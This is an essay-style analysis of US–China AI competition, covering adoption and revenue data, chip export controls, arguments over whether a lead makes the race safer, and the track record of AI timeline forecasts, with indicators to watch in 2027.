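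Evidence on which country adopts AI faster is poor. In a 2024 survey for the software company SAS, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said their organisations used generative AI, against 65 per cent of Americans. But early that year the US Census Bureau found that only about 5 per cent of American businesses used AI to produce goods or services. SAS surveyed decision-makers at organisations likely to buy its software, while the Census Bureau surveyed businesses of every size. With American estimates this far apart, the 18-point gap in the SAS survey doesn't reliably show which country is ahead. Beijing's August 2025 plan calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027, but that target isn't evidence of actual use.

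Revenue is a firmer measure, and the United States is far ahead on it. Epoch AI finds that six leading Chinese companies together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the two American companies had combined revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, so the six Chinese companies would earn roughly $10 billion. Revenue understates Chinese use, because many of the models are free to download and the paid ones have often been cheaper. If Chinese prices were a third of American ones, as Kimi K3's cost per task was in July, a tenth of the revenue would mean about 30 per cent of the use.

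Chip scarcity is only part of the reason for the gap. DeepSeek says its model brings in about $17 per hour from each Ascend 950, or roughly $149,000 a year if the chip runs nonstop. At that rate, about 67,000 chips would earn $10 billion, and Huawei is making some 1.5 million this year. DeepSeek's figure comes from busy, carefully tuned servers, and most companies will earn much less per chip. But even at a tenth of that rate, the six companies could earn all their AI revenue on fewer than half of the Ascends made in 2026. The rest of China's chips train models, serve free users or rank videos.

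Chip shortages still slow some businesses, including Alibaba's cloud division. If adoption matters more than invention, export controls help the United States only to the extent that they prevent Chinese companies from serving users who want to pay.

Low revenue would also limit how many chips China bought if Washington lifted the controls. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), the chip analyst Dylan Patel argues that Anthropic and OpenAI will outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. Chinese AI developers with a tenth of the income would often be outbid even without export controls. Alibaba and Tencent could draw on profits from shopping and games, so they might do better than their AI revenue suggests.

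### Would a lead make the race safer?

Some of the people who expect advanced AI soonest fear the race more than losing it, so an early date doesn't lead everyone to favour controls. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about dates, but they agreed in their November discussion that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary. By then Kokotajlo's group had published the kind of agreement it would prefer. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which the two governments agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, check each other's compliance, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

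The objection to racing is that it could cause accidents or war. A company with a rival just behind it has a reason to skip tests, and a government that expects to fall permanently behind may decide to attack while it still can. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* recounts a war game about a fast take-off in 2027 in which the United States and China fought each other even though the AI systems were fairly benign. The game shows that the danger needn't come from the AI systems themselves, but one game with a self-selected group of players is weak evidence of how likely such a war is.

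Supporters of controls, including Amodei, reply that a close race is the dangerous kind, and that a country well ahead has room to slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this mathematically. In the model, teams can trade safety for speed, and the leader takes more care when its lead is larger and less when it is more opposed to a rival winning. Chip controls lengthen the American lead, which should make the leader more careful, but they may also deepen hostility on both sides, which should make it less careful.

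The delay that controls cause is also fairly short. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year and both countries' stocks of chips grow 2.5-fold a year, doubling the American compute lead delays China by about another four months (log 2 ÷ log 7.5 of a year). If research ran 1.7 times as fast in both countries, the added delay would be about three months. Four months could be enough to finish a round of safety testing, but hardly enough to solve a difficult research problem.

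American companies might not use a longer lead to be more cautious, because their closest rivals are each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made all of the top ten models on the Artificial Analysis index in December. A longer lead over the Chinese developer Moonshot doesn't help Anthropic slow down if OpenAI keeps going. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead at full speed. Christiano wants them to pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment catch up. A lead over China makes that pause easier to defend in Washington, but only an agreement or a law would make all the American companies take it.

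Theft could also erase the lead. Lifland and colleagues warn that China will probably be able to steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Controls would still matter, because China would need chips to run the AI. With a sixth of the compute, it could run about a sixth as many copies.

Much of this reasoning is driven by the fear that AI will give one side a decisive military advantage, a premise some scholars reject. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, a global-affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls *AI 2027* a "speculative smorgasbord" of security worries. If AI won't be decisive, neither a desperate race nor a pre-emptive attack makes sense, and much of the case for controls that depends on a lead paying off soon fails too.

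### How earlier forecasts have done

Most forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd compared predictions with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated AI most. Specialists did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. The largest error came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but AI did so in September 2026.

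*AI 2027* has done better than most forecasts, though its forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to 75 per cent. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that worked on the original timeline, recalls that during 2025 Kokotajlo's median date for AI that codes better than the best engineers slipped to 2029 and Lifland's to about 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar coding milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group is responding to evidence when it changes its dates by a year or more every few months, but its current dates will probably move again.

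This record supports the early camp's view of what models can do and the late camp's view of how much they have changed so far. Todd notes that forecasters rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Adoption is nevertheless ahead of predictions. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts for a nearer milestone, when an AI model will succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2037. All three groups expected the best model to manage tasks of three to four hours by the end of 2026. According to Todd, a model had already passed three hours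 in April, when the survey opened.

The speed of research inside the laboratories in 2027 will distinguish the two camps better than what AI products can do by then. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed, but Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence next year, would expect those as well.

| What to watch in 2027 | Points to an early date | Points to a late date |
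|---|---|---|
| METR's measure of Anthropic's pace, 1.9 times the old rate in late 2026 | It rises further | It falls back towards 1 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads, 26% in August 2026 and under 1% in February | It passes half | It levels off |
| Hiring of human researchers at leading laboratories | Laboratories stop hiring | They compete for people as before |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, which Todd expects to reach 12% by 2027 | Little bearing | It stays near 6%, and GDP shows nothing |

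METR's measure is the most useful of these, provided Anthropic lets METR publish the evidence withheld the first time. A pace that held steady at 1.9 would still be informative, because Lifland and colleagues calculate that the recent trend leads to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 even without further acceleration.
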